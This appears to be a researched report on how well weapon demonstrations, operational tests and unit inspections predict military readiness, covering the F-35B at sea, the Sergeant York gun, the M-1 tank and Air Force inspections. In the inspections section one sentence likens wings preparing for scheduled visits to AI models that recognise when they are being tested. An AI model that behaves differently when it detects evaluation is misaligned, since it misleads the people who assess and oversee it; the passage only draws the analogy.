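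The jets lacked equipment they would need in a fight. They had no nose sensors for the system that warns of missile launches. Pilots either could not use the night camera in their helmets or could use it only above 5,000 feet, and some jets had limited radar modes. When a combat system developed a fault, the Marines often ignored it as long as the jet could fly safely. BF-42, the replacement aircraft, counted as able to fly on all three of its evenings aboard although its electronic warfare system had failed. The 55 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share of jets that were ready to fight. Nobody collected data on how often the combat systems worked, so the true figure is unknown. Several pilots praised the radar and other sensors, but the only signals around them came from ordinary civilian ships and aircraft.

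No jet was cleared to carry weapons in flight, so the demonstration could not show how long crews need to arm jets between missions or reveal faults that appear only when a weapon leaves the aircraft. When the Marines practised loading bombs and missiles onto parked jets, they found that they could not check the release mechanism beforehand because they had no external power on deck. Loading some of the bombs also meant disconnecting the launcher, which would have invalidated an earlier check. If a pin bent during reconnection, the pilot would learn of it only when the bomb failed to drop.

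Marines did most of the maintenance, but at least ten engineers from Lockheed Martin, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce sailed with them. Lockheed Martin's engineers investigated a faulty fuel pump with a diagnostic tool that the Marines lacked. Other company staff corrected maintenance records remotely from Texas and Florida. Because of this help, observers could not tell whether a squadron on its own would have repaired the jets as quickly, or at all. According to DOT&E, the engineers aboard would not take part in combat operations, so the law would have barred them from an initial operational test.

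The carts designed to supply power and cooling air on the flight deck were not ready. The Marines brought substitutes but could use them only in the hangar because of concern about electromagnetic interference. On deck, mechanics refuelling on battery power had no fuel gauge on the control panel, and at first they sometimes pumped in much more fuel than they intended. They eventually did most refuelling with the engine running, which lengthened each start-up or shutdown. These workarounds could hide how much time and labour the intended equipment needs, and any faults it has.

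Spare parts came from a special kit of 2,572 items, because the logistics system that would stock ships for real deployments was still in development. The kit held only one of the eight repairable parts that mechanics requested. The Marine Corps had MV-22 tiltrotor aircraft standing by to fetch the rest, and one part got from Fort Worth to the ship within 18 hours. After a replacement fuel pump arrived damaged, supply staff arranged to send three more so that at least one would work. Far from the United States, the same jets might have waited days or weeks for parts, and their availability could have been much lower.

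The Marines only rehearsed some of the maintenance. To see whether they could replace an engine or an ejection seat at sea, they laid out equipment and talked through the instructions without removing anything. They could not have replaced a seat, because the programme was still developing an adapter for the stand. According to DOT&E, an MV-22 flew one module of an engine to the ship, although Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the aircraft had apparently carried a spare engine. DOT&E also reported that the module was already damaged, so nobody could learn whether the flight would harm a good one.

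Most of these gaps made the event easier than a deployment, which makes the poor availability more significant. But the missing carts made the work harder, and DOT&E expected the production versions to ease some of the problems. Most of the pilots were new to ships, and the staged maintenance took mechanics away from repairs. A later squadron with better equipment and more practice might have exceeded 55 per cent availability even on a crowded ship. DOT&E therefore limited its warning to the near term and to the aircraft's "present state of maturity".

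### What the Marines learned

DOT&E called the event useful training and a necessary step in getting the F-35B ready for sea. Squadron mechanics and the ship's crew worked together with the aircraft for the first time. The Marines replaced a fuel pump at sea, and on 27 May four jets landed one after another on the same spot in about three and a half minutes.

The demonstration did provide firm evidence of reduced tyre wear. After 100 vertical landings, the Marines had replaced only one worn tyre. At the rate recorded ashore in early 2014, when jets mostly used runways, they would have replaced about 20. The shore figures came partly from an older tyre, but DOT&E still considered the evidence strong. Landings were the right measure for tyre wear, and the Marines had made enough of them to support a conclusion about the rate.

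The faults they found were probably more valuable. When mechanics started the jet's onboard power unit at night, its strobe lights came on for several minutes, which could reveal the ship's position. Water got into the gun pod's container, and the pod grew mould and began to corrode. A lift-fan vibration warning went off seven times and made a lot of work for mechanics, who never found anything wrong. The ship's crew could see where the jets were but could not exchange target data with them.

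DOT&E wanted the Marines to go back to sea with a full complement of aircraft and more ambitious goals for weapons and combat systems. It also recommended that later tests at sea last longer, perhaps up to a month, and keep staged maintenance separate from flying operations.

### The declaration of July 2015

Davis had told reporters that the event was "highly successful" and that the problems were "little things", such as a missing part or tool. He also said that ALIS, the computer system that manages F-35 maintenance and supply, had performed "very well". DOT&E found that ALIS ran faster than before, but transferring the jets' records to the ship had been so slow that Marines went off base, downloaded the files over commercial Wi-Fi and carried them back on CDs. Ten Marines who used ALIS gave it an average usability score of about 66 out of 100, which DOT&E classed as marginally acceptable.

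On 31 July, nine days after Gilmore's memo, the Marine Corps declared that its first F-35B squadron had reached initial operational capability and was "ready for world-wide deployment". In the announcement, U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines Corps declares the F-35B operational* (2015), General Joseph Dunford, the head of the service, said that the squadron had met the criteria in a June 2014 report to Congress. The squadron had ten Block 2B jets with the necessary weapons clearances, and the training, support and infrastructure to deploy to a ship or a rough airfield. It could also carry out six kinds of mission, including close air support for troops.

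Much of the Marine Corps's criteria is a list of things a squadron must have in place, and it can have them all without anyone measuring how often its missions succeed. The declaration could therefore be correct by those criteria while DOT&E was also correct that the Wasp event had not shown readiness for combat. But the criteria that a squadron can carry out six kinds of mission and is ready to deploy worldwide are claims about performance, and both need evidence about the complete system.

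The Wasp event was only part of the evidence Dunford cited, which included seven weeks of flying at sea, large exercises, and a recent evaluation with live weapons. The event supplied less than two of those weeks, and the rest presumably came from deployments in 2011 and 2013, which used developmental test aircraft. A Marine Corps team had also just inspected the squadron, giving pilots written exams and assessing them in four flights and three simulator sessions, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *VMFA-121 Achieves IOC, Hosts Media Day* (2015).

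DOT&E's wider evidence on Block 2B was less encouraging. *F-35 JSF*, its review of the programme for fiscal year 2015, reported that a Block 2B jet could carry just two bombs and two air-to-air missiles, and that in combat it would need others to help it avoid threats and find targets. In 11 of 12 weapons trials during development, test controllers had to intervene to make sure the jet found and engaged its target, so clearance to carry a weapon did not mean that a pilot could reliably use it alone.

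### The formal test

Block 2B never had its formal evaluation. In his memo, Gilmore discussed the planned initial operational test of a later version, Block 3F, which was supposed to make up for the Wasp event's shortcomings.

That test formally began in December 2018, after some early trials that year. The team finished its open-air trials in June 2021, but the plan also required 64 trials in a simulator because no test range could reproduce dense modern air defences. The simulator trials made up 42 per cent of all planned mission trials, according to DOT&E's fiscal year 2022 review, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. The simulator was not ready until September 2023, and DOT&E reported that it still had 65 known deficiencies when the trials began.

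The final report (DOT&E, 2024) is public only with heavy redactions that remove most of the combat results, but its findings on suitability are clearer. None of the three versions of the F-35 met all its key requirements, and the aircraft missed most of its suitability thresholds. Repairing a critical failure on the test squadron's F-35Bs took 8.9 hours on average, against a limit of 4.5. In 13 of 20 large open-air trials, too few aircraft were working for the team to fly the planned formations of four jets of the same version, even though the test squadrons had higher priority for spare parts than such units usually get.

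Later evidence therefore supported DOT&E's warning after the Wasp event. The problem also extended beyond test squadrons. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Watchdog Blames Lockheed for Poor F-35 Maintenance* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the American F-35 fleet was available only half the time in fiscal year 2024. Combat units have sometimes done better, meeting the programme's 65 per cent target in fiscal year 2022 with the help of newer jets and priority for parts.

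The formal test addressed only some of the gaps that DOT&E had identified in the Wasp demonstration. The jets fought mock battles against opposing aircraft and simulated air defences, and they released real weapons in separate trials. But the test deployments were short and lacked a full set of spares and a full complement of aircraft. The exercise to measure how many sorties the F-35B could sustain took place on land, at Yuma in Arizona, with five jets. Nobody assessed how dependence on contractors would affect combat operations. An incident during the Yuma deployment hinted at the effect. An electrical fault damaged two ALIS hard drives, and the squadron did not fly for two days, until contractors arrived with new ones.

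A later event at sea, in 2022, did address crowding. The services put twenty F-35Bs aboard another assault ship, USS Tripoli, under a test plan that DOT&E had approved for the ship rather than the aircraft. DOT&E then recommended more refuelling stations and more secure workspace.

The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024, a month after the final report. DOT&E noted that Lockheed Martin had by then been building the aircraft for nearly thirteen years.

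## Can a weapon demonstration stand in for an operational test?

The F-35B flew from the Wasp with one version of its software and went through its formal test years later with another, so it is hard to say how well the first event predicted the second. The US Army's Sergeant York air-defence gun and M-1 tank, from the 1970s and 1980s, allow a cleaner comparison. The Army wanted them to fight side by side, and Moyer (2010) points out in *Testing and Evaluation of Military Systems in a High Stakes Environment* that it bought them in much the same way. In each case two companies built rival prototypes with little supervision, the Army chose a winner after a trial, and production started before development had finished. The M-1 is still in service, but the Defense Secretary cancelled the Sergeant York in 1985.

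### The Sergeant York

The Sergeant York, or DIVAD (Division Air Defense), had a crew of three and twin 40-millimetre guns aimed by radar and computer. The Army needed it to shoot down helicopters and low-flying aircraft that attacked tanks at the front, and planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion. It hoped to have the first unit ready in six and a half years by using parts that already worked on other weapons and testing less than usual before production. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) traces the main tests and the decisions that followed.

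| Test | What it involved | Result | Decision that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot-off, June to November 1980 | Prototypes from Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics | Many faults in both | The Army chose Ford |
| Check test, November 1981 to January 1982 | Ford's prototype, to see whether Ford had fixed the faults | Some faults remained | The Army started production in May 1982 |
| Limited test, July 1984 | Three production guns for five days | Inconclusive | The Defense Secretary put off further production |
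| Developmental test, December 1984 to May 1985 | Production guns, against the contract's specifications | Met 141 of 163 | None until the operational results came in |
| Operational test, April to June 1985 | 51 valid mock battles | Pentagon and Army evaluators disagreed | The Defense Secretary cancelled the gun |

Warning signs appeared early. The prototypes arrived so unfinished that the Army cancelled a 30-day demonstration planned for before the shoot-off. In January 1980 GAO had recommended developing both guns further before choosing, because tests of durability and ease of maintenance would otherwise come too late to affect the choice. The Pentagon replied that those tests would probably turn out much the same for both guns, and that the time and money were needed elsewhere.

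Officials disagreed about the check test. According to Moyer, an Army general told Congress that the gun had met 11 of 12 requirements. Connor (1984), testifying to the Senate for GAO, said that the faults found in the shoot-off remained. At the same hearing, according to GAO's *Production Of Some Major Weapon Systems Began With Only Limited Operational Test* (1985), the Pentagon's inspector general said that the Army had released the complete operational results only after it decided to start production, and that it had analyzed the developmental results selectively.

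Waiting for better evidence would have cost money, because Ford's contract fixed the prices of three yearly orders and tied each order to a calendar date rather than to the gun's performance. GAO concluded that officials gave these prices too much weight.

The Army then tried three times to begin a seven-month reliability test in 1982 and gave up because the prototype gun was unfit. In a durability test that called for 15,000 rounds and 4,000 miles, the gun fired about 3,600 rounds and travelled less than 300 miles, because time ran short and its subsystems kept failing. According to GAO, the Army mentioned only in its summary for Congress that there had been fewer events than planned. Moyer assigns the durability figures to the five-day limited test of 1984, probably by mistake, since five days is too short for 4,000 miles of driving.

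The limited test looked much like an operational test, with production guns, soldiers and moving targets. But the crews had little training, there were no proper spares or support equipment, and the contractor maintained the guns and processed the data. Connor reported that the crews worked well and that the guns hit moving targets and tracked several aircraft at once. The guns also had trouble keeping up with tanks, coping with jamming at longer distances and staying in working order.

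Moyer quotes a Washington Post report that the gun succeeded only after testers attached radar reflectors to the target. The rotors on the Army's mock helicopters turned too slowly for the gun's radar to lock on, which may be why the testers added the reflectors. That would be a reasonable fix for a faulty target, but it would also make the result weak evidence about whether the radar could find a real helicopter.

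### Four verdicts on one test

The Army held the 1985 operational test when the Sergeant York was in its fourth year of production. The test was the first attempt to see how the gun performed in anything like a battle. Aircraft attacked a friendly force in half-hour trials, and the testers compared the force's losses when the Sergeant York protected it with its losses when the Vulcan did. The Vulcan was the older gun that the Army wanted to replace. The Army had decided in advance that the Sergeant York would count as effective if losses to air attack were 27 to 36 per cent lower than with the Vulcan.

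Three Army organisations evaluated the results in turn, and each was more favourable than the last. The first, an experimentation centre, thought that the 51 trial battles were too few and too varied. It gave more weight to the gun's roughly 1,200 opportunities to engage an aircraft, although opportunities within one battle are not independent trials, and concluded that the gun was ineffective. The Army's operational test agency counted battles instead, excluding those in which it judged that the aircraft had posed no threat. It concluded that the gun met the criterion, but acknowledged that the criterion had limitations. The Army Secretary's office then declared the gun significantly better than the Vulcan without mentioning those limitations. The Pentagon told GAO that these were stages of a single evaluation, and that the final assessors had more and better data.

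DOT&E, then a new office, reviewed the same data and concluded that the gun did not adequately protect the force. Helicopters had fired on the troops from beyond the gun's range. DOT&E also judged the gun unsuitable for combat because it was so often out of action. The Army required it to be available 90 per cent of the time, but it had been available 64 per cent of the time at best. The Army's own test agency estimated that including time spent waiting for parts and paperwork would have lowered the figure to 33 per cent.

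Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted DOT&E's assessment and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, after 64 guns had been delivered. The government had spent $1.8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Research, Testing, Production Phases Overlap* (1985).

The developmental test had suggested the opposite, if judged only by its total. Some of the 22 missed specifications were serious. For example, the gun's power and actuation system ran for 36 hours between failures instead of the required 260. But even a gun that met every specification could not have hit a helicopter that was out of range. Ford's warranty also covered only the specifications. The company had to correct any design that missed one, but owed the Army nothing if a gun that met them all did badly in a mock battle.

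Moyer argues instead that the gun was basically sound and was cancelled because the Army had too little test data to answer hostile journalists and politicians. Some press stories do seem to have been unfair. One reported that the gun had aimed at the fan of an outhouse. The Army said the fan was on a building, that the radar was designed to notice spinning blades, and that the crew quickly ignored the fan. But Moyer assumes that the Army's testimony to Congress was candid, and does not discuss the mock battles of 1985. The best data available supported critics who said the gun could not stop helicopters, so more data would not have refuted them.

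### The M-1 tank

The M-1 also had many faults. Chrysler won the competition against General Motors in 1976 and delivered 11 pilot tanks in 1978. In the operational test that followed, the Army put a platoon of five M-1s into a company of older tanks and ran the company through combat exercises. Moyer reports that the tanks fired 4,689 rounds and drove 19,097 miles, more than the planned 2,500 rounds and 12,500 miles. Contractor and developmental testing added 49,000 miles.

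The tanks averaged 104 miles between failures in operational testing, against a goal of 272. GAO (1979) recommended that the Army delay production until the tank was more reliable. The Army wanted to go ahead, partly to keep the favourable prices it had negotiated in 1976. The same pressure later affected the Sergeant York. Production began in May 1979, but the Defense Secretary limited it to 30 tanks a month until the Army had dealt with the problems.

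The Army then worked through the faults one at a time. Tracks had been coming off in deep, moist sand, so engineers redesigned the sprocket and hub and tightened the track. They also rerouted the hydraulic lines to stop leaks. The Army drove five tanks 6,000 miles each to check these repairs. The turbine engine was a bigger worry because dust got into it and the Army had never put one in a ground vehicle before. The Army had asked for $30 million to run the engine for 30,000 hours, about seven times what the contractors had recommended.

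GAO's *XM1 Tank's Reliability Is Still Uncertain* reports that the average distance between failures rose from 145 miles in February 1979 to 299 by October, but that the later tests were less comprehensive and less rigorous. GAO's *Matters Relating to the M1 Tank* (1981) repeats this criticism and adds that the tanks had received maintenance that crews could not expect in combat.

In the last round of tests, in 1981, the M-1 met virtually all its major combat requirements. Its official score of 126 miles between system failures beat the goal of 101. The goal two years earlier had been 272, so the two scores probably count different kinds of failure. The official score also left out what the Army called essential maintenance, which mechanics had to do every 43 to 48 miles, according to GAO's *Large-Scale Production Of The M1 Tank Should Be Delayed* (1981).

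The engine was still the main problem. The Army required at least a 50 per cent chance that a tank would go 4,000 miles without a new engine, transmission or final drive. The estimate from the tests was 37 per cent, and engines at Fort Knox were failing even more often than in 1979. The Defense Secretary nevertheless lifted the limit on production in September 1981, relying largely on an expert panel's forecast that modifications would bring the tank up to standard, whereas GAO wanted to wait for proof.

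The M-1 later dominated the battlefield in the 1991 Gulf War, which supports the testers' view of its fighting ability. That success does not show that the 1981 decision was well founded. The panel's forecast could have been wrong, leaving the Army with a large fleet of excellent tanks whose engines needed constant replacement.

The Army tested the M-1 thoroughly and the Sergeant York too little, but the kind of fault each weapon had also mattered. The M-1 could already do its job, though its faults made it expensive and troublesome to keep running. Engineers could redesign a part, drive the tank a few thousand miles and see whether the part held. The Sergeant York could not do its job. Better reliability would have put more guns in the field, but helicopters could still have attacked from beyond their range. The Army held an operational test of the M-1 before production, which gave it a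 good chance of discovering the tank's weaknesses by then. It began producing the Sergeant York without first confirming that the gun could protect troops from helicopters.

### Early results as a reason to start production

GAO examined five weapons, including the Sergeant York, that the services were developing and producing at the same time. It found that all five had entered production without the operational testing originally planned. The other four were the F/A-18 fighter, the B-1B bomber, and two missiles.

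One of the missiles was HARM, which homes in on enemy radars. The Pentagon defended the decision to start producing it by citing 13 successes in 18 developmental firings, during which the Navy's operational testers had mostly just watched. That is a success rate of 72 per cent, but the 95 per cent lower confidence bound is about 50 per cent, even if every firing was independent and resembled combat.

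The other missile was a nuclear cruise missile launched from Air Force bombers. Four had crashed before the production decision. In its summary for Congress, the Air Force described some launches that ended in crashes as partial successes because the missile had achieved other objectives first. Strategic Air Command, which would have to use the missile, counted such launches as failures. The test ranges also did not resemble the terrain the missile would fly over in a war, and the Air Force did not gain access to more realistic airspace until 1984, two years after deployment.

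The Pentagon accepted that these programmes had done less operational testing than usual. It argued that the weapons were urgent, that delay was expensive, and that it had kept production low in almost every case until more results came in. Low production reduces the harm from late testing but does not eliminate it. Operational testing of the F/A-18 later revealed problems that required expensive changes to aircraft already built.

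### Operational tests that fell short

An operational test can have the same weaknesses as a demonstration. GAO's 1988 review of six weapons found their testing inadequate. The six were a scout helicopter, the Aquila drone, the Tomahawk cruise missile, a destroyer's air-defence system, the infrared Maverick missile and a night-navigation system for aircraft.

In four of the six tests, the operators were not typical users. Testers had mostly chosen them from a pool with unusual skill or experience, and GAO called them "golden crews". Contractors often helped with maintenance that soldiers would have to do alone in the field. In the Aquila test, which DOT&E observed, a contractor's technician walked into the crew area uninvited and gave advice during a mission.

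The simulated enemy was also too easy to defeat. GAO could compare it with Pentagon intelligence in five cases, and found significant problems in all five. Some targets were hotter, slower or less well camouflaged than real ones would be. Some crews knew the test range or received cues that removed the element of surprise. In one test, the team telephoned the target area for weather data.

In September 1988, GAO told Congress that the Pentagon had often altered test plans significantly after their initial approval, making the tests less realistic in ways that favoured the weapon. An official who checked only the approved plan would have thought these tests harder than they were. The full review describes three cases in which the loss of realism favoured the weapon.

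The analysis introduced more bias. Some analysts removed valid data or lowered the performance criteria after seeing the results. One service's test agency reported that a weapon had shown "vast superiority" over its competitors, although it had done better in only two of the five missions compared. GAO accepted that limits of time, money and safety made some of these problems unavoidable, but saw no reason why the services could not report them fully.

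Officials could not tell from these tests which of the six weapons deserved their scores. The weapons were not necessarily bad, since even an excellent weapon can receive an inflated score.

Eight years later, the situation had improved somewhat. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operational Testing Performed on Weapons Systems* (1996) judged that the policies for portraying enemy forces realistically were generally adequate. But it also found that the services had not properly assessed how a test's limitations affected its conclusions for any of the 15 systems reviewed. DOT&E disagreed, saying that its plans and reports had not denied decision-makers any essential information.

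### Missile-defence intercepts

Tests of Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the American defence against long-range missiles, fall between a demonstration and an operational test. The system launches interceptors from silos in Alaska and California, and each interceptor releases a small vehicle that steers itself into an incoming warhead in space. The tests use real interceptors and military crews, but the organisers choose the target, its path and roughly when it will fly.

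In several early tests the target also carried a beacon, because no suitable radar was positioned to track it early in its flight. The beacon helped controllers send the interceptor towards the right region of space, and the vehicle then found the target with its own sensors. These hits showed that the vehicle could home in on and hit a warhead, but not that the whole system could detect and track a missile that arrived without warning.

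Between October 1999 and December 2023, interceptors hit their targets in 12 of 20 attempts. (Some tallies have 21 attempts because they include a 2007 test in which the target failed.) In two of the unsuccessful attempts, the interceptor never left its silo. The last four attempts all succeeded and were more demanding. The 2017 test was the first against a target of intercontinental range, and in 2019 two interceptors flew against a single target.

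Four successes in a row give a lower bound of only 47 per cent on the success rate, and that assumes identical trials, whereas both the interceptors and the scenarios changed between tests. Commanders could compensate for a modest success rate by firing several interceptors at each missile. If each had a 60 per cent chance of hitting, independently of the others, four would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one hit. But the extra interceptors would add little if they all shared a design flaw or if the same decoy fooled them all, and a few carefully arranged flights can't show how likely such shared failures are.

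### The case for speed

Waiting for a complete operational test also has disadvantages. Soldiers have to fight with the old weapon in the meantime, and the threat may have changed by the time the new one arrives. Cancelling the Sergeant York saved money, but it left the Army with the older Vulcan.

The Army's accelerated approach succeeded with the Multiple Launch Rocket System, which it bought in much the same way as the Sergeant York, with a competition, a short combined test and early production. The system was ready for service in just over six years, four months later than planned, while seven Army weapons that GAO chose for comparison had taken nearly 12 years on average. GAO suggested several reasons for the success. The rocket launcher was a simpler weapon that did not have to find or track moving targets. Its reliability was only 1 per cent below the minimum when full production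 began. The Army had also scheduled a second operational test before the decision on full production, which the original plan for the Sergeant York did not include.

Testing less, however, slowed the Sergeant York programme. The Army had so little performance data to support its 1981 budget request that the programme lost that year's production money, which alone added 17 months to the schedule. By the time the programme was cancelled, the Army expected the gun to take ten years.

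In November 2025 the Defense Secretary ordered a reform of weapons buying that accepts more acquisition risk to field weapons sooner. According to GAO, the reform calls for less oversight of testing, fewer test requirements and a more adaptable approach, among other changes.

GAO's 2015 audit suggests that the Pentagon would not save much time by reducing oversight. Serious disputes with DOT&E were rare. In seven of the ten that GAO studied closely, the effects on cost and schedule were limited, and some had nothing to do with operational testing. An independent assessment that the Pentagon commissioned in 2011 also found no significant evidence that testers typically impose unplanned costs or delays.

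The exceptions were expensive, however. Besides the disputes over a destroyer and the F-35, another dispute, over whether to postpone tests of an aircraft carrier's ability to survive attack by several years, affected the Navy's plans for deploying the ship. The audit also examined disputes, so it would miss unnecessary tests that programme managers quietly accepted. It is therefore better evidence that DOT&E rarely causes long delays by fighting with programmes than that the whole testing system is efficient.

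GAO has more recently advised changing when testing happens. In its December 2025 audit, it argued that tests often get the blame for delays that began with unrealistic plans, because testing reveals that a programme promised too much. GAO wants testers to help write the original plan for buying a weapon, to use the repeated cycles of testing and feedback that leading companies use, and to do some of their testing on digital twins, computer models that represent a particular physical system. The Pentagon's policies for its largest programmes mostly lacked these practices. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly with five, and rejected one.

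This advice supports holding more early events, but not treating them as a final test. GAO expects that combining developmental and operational testing could reduce separate operational testing at the end. Whether that reduction is safe depends on what the early events test. The Army could have learned a great deal about the Sergeant York from a cheap trial in which helicopters stayed as far away as real attackers would. Programme managers in a hurry have good reason to try the hardest part of the mission first, since finding a failure there early could save years of work.

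### The Army's new network

The Army is now using repeated early events to develop Next Generation Command and Control, a network of software, data links and radios that is supposed to give commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. The 4th Infantry Division tries it out in a monthly series called Ivy Sting. Soldiers use the network, and developers hear what went wrong and can make changes before the next event. This is close to what GAO recommends, and it is a better way to design software than writing a long specification and waiting years to see whether soldiers can use the result.

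The series is weaker evidence about how the network would perform in a war. Evaluators have called its communications resilient, but resilience is the ability to keep working under stress, and they acknowledge that they did not stress the communications to full capacity. A network that easily carries a brigade's messages may become very slow when a whole division uses it, or when an enemy jams half the radios and the rest must carry all the traffic. Until evaluators test those conditions, the evidence supports only the claim that the communications work under lighter loads.

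To fill this gap, the Army would need to increase the load until the network starts to fail and record the point at which that happens, rather than hold more events of the same size. It could do some of this at Project Convergence, its series of much larger experiments. It would also need to have ordinary signal soldiers make the repairs without the developers, and to leave the software unchanged while it tests one version. That last condition is hard to meet when the team improves its software every month. Each round of changes makes earlier results a little less relevant, so the Army would have to repeat the most important trials on the version it means to field.

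### How often do demonstrations mislead?

The known cases don't give a general rate because they weren't chosen at random. GAO looked into the Sergeant York because a senator had asked about a programme already in trouble. The ten disputes in the 2015 audit were among the most serious the services could name. Even in the 1988 review, which had explicit selection rules, GAO chose six of ten candidate weapons and left out the Sergeant York.

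Cases of the opposite kind are probably missing as well. If a radio does well in a modest demonstration and then works for twenty years, few people will write a report comparing the two. If officials abandon a weapon after a poor demonstration, usually no later test shows whether they were right. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a list of demonstrations drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, with a later operational test or a record of use for each.

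## Do inspections and exercises show that a military unit is ready?

A weapon that has passed its operational test stays much the same for years, but the unit that uses it changes every month. Soldiers leave and new ones arrive, vehicles wear out, and skills fade without practice. Armed forces therefore can't rely on a single test of a unit, so they ask commanders to rate their units at regular intervals and use inspections and exercises to check the ratings.

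### How a unit gets its rating

In the American system, a commander usually reports every month on whether the unit has enough qualified people, whether it has the equipment it should, whether that equipment works, and how well the unit is trained. Each area gets a level from 1 to 4, and the worst level normally becomes the overall rating. This makes sense because spare lorries can't make up for missing drivers. A unit rated C-1 can carry out its whole wartime mission, while one rated C-4 needs more people, equipment or training first. The commander separately judges whether the unit can perform each of its essential tasks.

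Much of this is counting, but commanders can raise or lower the overall rating if they explain why. Their judgement adds information, since a count of qualified gunners won't show that half of them met their crews last week. But this discretion also means that commanders are partly rating their own work. A poor rating may hurt a commander's career but may also bring in spare parts, so commanders can be tempted to rate their units too low as well as too high.

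Even counts of qualified personnel depend on who sets the standard. The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces' *Annual Report 2022* (2023), an official review of conditions in the German forces, describes a sailor who learned only 12 days ahead that he would join a NATO task force. He did not meet the requirements of the post, so the navy lowered them for him, which made him qualified on paper.

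One unit can also become more ready by taking equipment from another. Germany's tank school was supposed to have 34 Leopard 2 tanks for training, but in 2021 it had only 10 to 12. The average rose to between 18 and 20 in 2022, and the school sometimes borrowed tanks from a neighbouring battalion. The army planned to give the school its full allowance in 2023, knowing that this would leave fighting units short of tanks for a while. That was a reasonable choice, because the army has to keep training crews. But an inspector who visited only the school would have seen more tanks without seeing that some had come from other units.

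The Commissioner, who answers to the German parliament, visited more than 70 military sites in 2022. She wrote that nobody needed to mow the lawn for her or cover the rubbish bins with camouflage nets. She also asked commanders not to rehearse answers with their soldiers, and not to tell her they had enough people when they were 20 per cent short.

### What scheduled inspections measured

For decades the US Air Force ran operational readiness inspections, which were supposed to measure how well its wings could perform their wartime missions. A wing is a large unit, typically a base's aircraft and the people who fly, repair and support them. Separate compliance inspections checked whether a wing followed the rules, and many specialist offices sent their own assessors.

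The Air Force had six types of inspection in 1947 and more than 97 types of inspection, assessment and evaluation by 2010, according to *Charting the Course for a New Air Force Inspection System* (2013). RAND, a research institute, produced the report after the Air Force's inspector general asked it in 2010 to help reform the system. In 2009 a wing commander could expect some outside check to be under way on 57 per cent of days. Inspectors general accounted for only about 28 per cent of the days that inspectors and assessors spent at wings.

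The researchers watched one compliance inspection, held focus groups with 71 inspectors, and talked to 96 people at three wings that had just been inspected. They did not study readiness inspections in the same way, so their findings about preparation apply to readiness inspections only by analogy. The inspector general who paid for the study also wanted to change the system. Participants may have felt free to complain, but the inspectors and the people at the inspected wings described the same habits.

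A wing usually got about a year's notice of a full compliance inspection. Up to 100 inspectors then visited for about a week. People at the wings described preparing elaborate briefing books, painting buildings that did not need it and providing hospitality. One sergeant in a focus group said the system was "training airmen to fake it". A wing leader compared the result to a sports team trying to stay at its peak, which no team can do for long.

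In one of RAND's examples, inspectors come every four years and the wing spends nine months preparing, so they see it in a condition that it is in less than a fifth of the time. The same problem affects anyone testing something that can tell when it is being tested, including evaluators of AI models that recognise tests. Some inspectors avoided this problem by ignoring recent records and reading those from nine to about 24 months earlier, before the wing had started preparing. But wing commanders usually serve for two years, so the older records often reflected the work of a commander who had already left.

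Some of this preparation had lasting value, since training records that a wing corrects for an inspection are still correct after the inspectors leave. Many of the people RAND interviewed believed that standards slipped between inspections, and one predicted that if inspections were four years apart, everything would be wrong after two years. RAND noted that nobody offered solid evidence for this and treated it as professional judgement.

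Under rules the Air Force adopted in 2013, a wing commander inspects the wing and reports on its condition, and the inspector general's team checks the reports over a two-year cycle. *No more redundant inspections* (Salanitri, 2013) quotes the director of inspections as saying commanders could now focus on "mission readiness, not inspection readiness". The inspector general thought that each hour spent helping commanders find and fix problems would save at least ten. The article, which came from the Air Force's own press office, gives no data for this estimate.

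The reform reduced the incentive to perform for outsiders, but it relied more on commanders to be honest about their own wings. Participants in RAND's study had worried about this beforehand. Inspectors said some wings researched and tracked every problem, while others ticked "yes" for every item. One thought few people would report failings up the chain of command if doing so might get them fired. RAND suggested borrowing from the FAA's voluntary programmes for reporting aviation safety problems and letting people in a wing report weaknesses anonymously.

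RAND also questioned inspecting every wing at the same interval. The FAA varies how often it inspects airlines based on the risk of the activity, the airline's past performance and the number of inspectors available. RAND suspected that this approach removes more risk for the same effort. Many airmen preferred a fixed two-year cycle because it ensures that every commander faces an inspection before finishing a tour.

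It is hard to tell whether the 2013 reform made wings readier. Military Times reported that the share of Air Force aircraft able to fly at least one of their missions fell to 62 per cent in fiscal year 2024, the lowest in recent memory. But aircraft also got older and spare parts ran short, so the decline does not show that the reform failed.

### What surprise and random sampling can fix

In 2025 the Air Force began to emphasize combat readiness more in its inspections. That July, for example, inspectors tested whether a transport wing at Dyess Air Force Base in Texas could send out people and equipment quickly under realistic time pressure. In late January 2026 Lieutenant General Scott Pleus, the acting vice chief of staff, announced that combat readiness inspections would come without notice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Orders No-Notice Readiness Inspections to Hold Commanders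 to Account* reports that he also promised the Air Force would not go back to sending dozens of inspectors to a base. It was not yet clear how often the new inspections would happen.

Surprise inspections limit how much a unit can prepare. When RAND did its study, the rules allowed up to 72 hours' warning for a "no notice" inspection, which is enough time to arrange lodging for the inspectors but not to retrain a squadron. Most of the people RAND interviewed liked the idea. Several said that it would save work, but RAND pointed out that staying ready all the time ought to take more effort than getting ready occasionally. The airmen replied that much of the old preparation had done nothing for readiness. Some also wanted inspectors to replace the five grades, from unsatisfactory to outstanding, with something close to pass or fail, because units would not do cosmetic work such as painting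 a hangar just to pass.

Random sampling prevents a wing from steering inspectors towards its best equipment and people. RAND found that inspectors mostly learned to sample on the job. One described checking a stock of 100 radios by asking for particular ones and enlarging the sample if some were missing. Suppose ten are missing. If the inspector picks five at random, there is a 58 per cent chance that all five will be there, in which case the inspector will probably move on. With a sample of twenty, the chance of finding none missing drops below 10 per cent.

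Inspectors also need to decide what the sample is for. Some inspectors RAND met looked for the weakest trainees, because those trainees get a commander into trouble. Others took a mixture of strong, average and weak performers. The first method finds a wing's worst problems, and the second describes its usual condition. The same wing could therefore score low by the first method and high by the second, so a headquarters that compares wings inspected by different methods may rank them wrongly.

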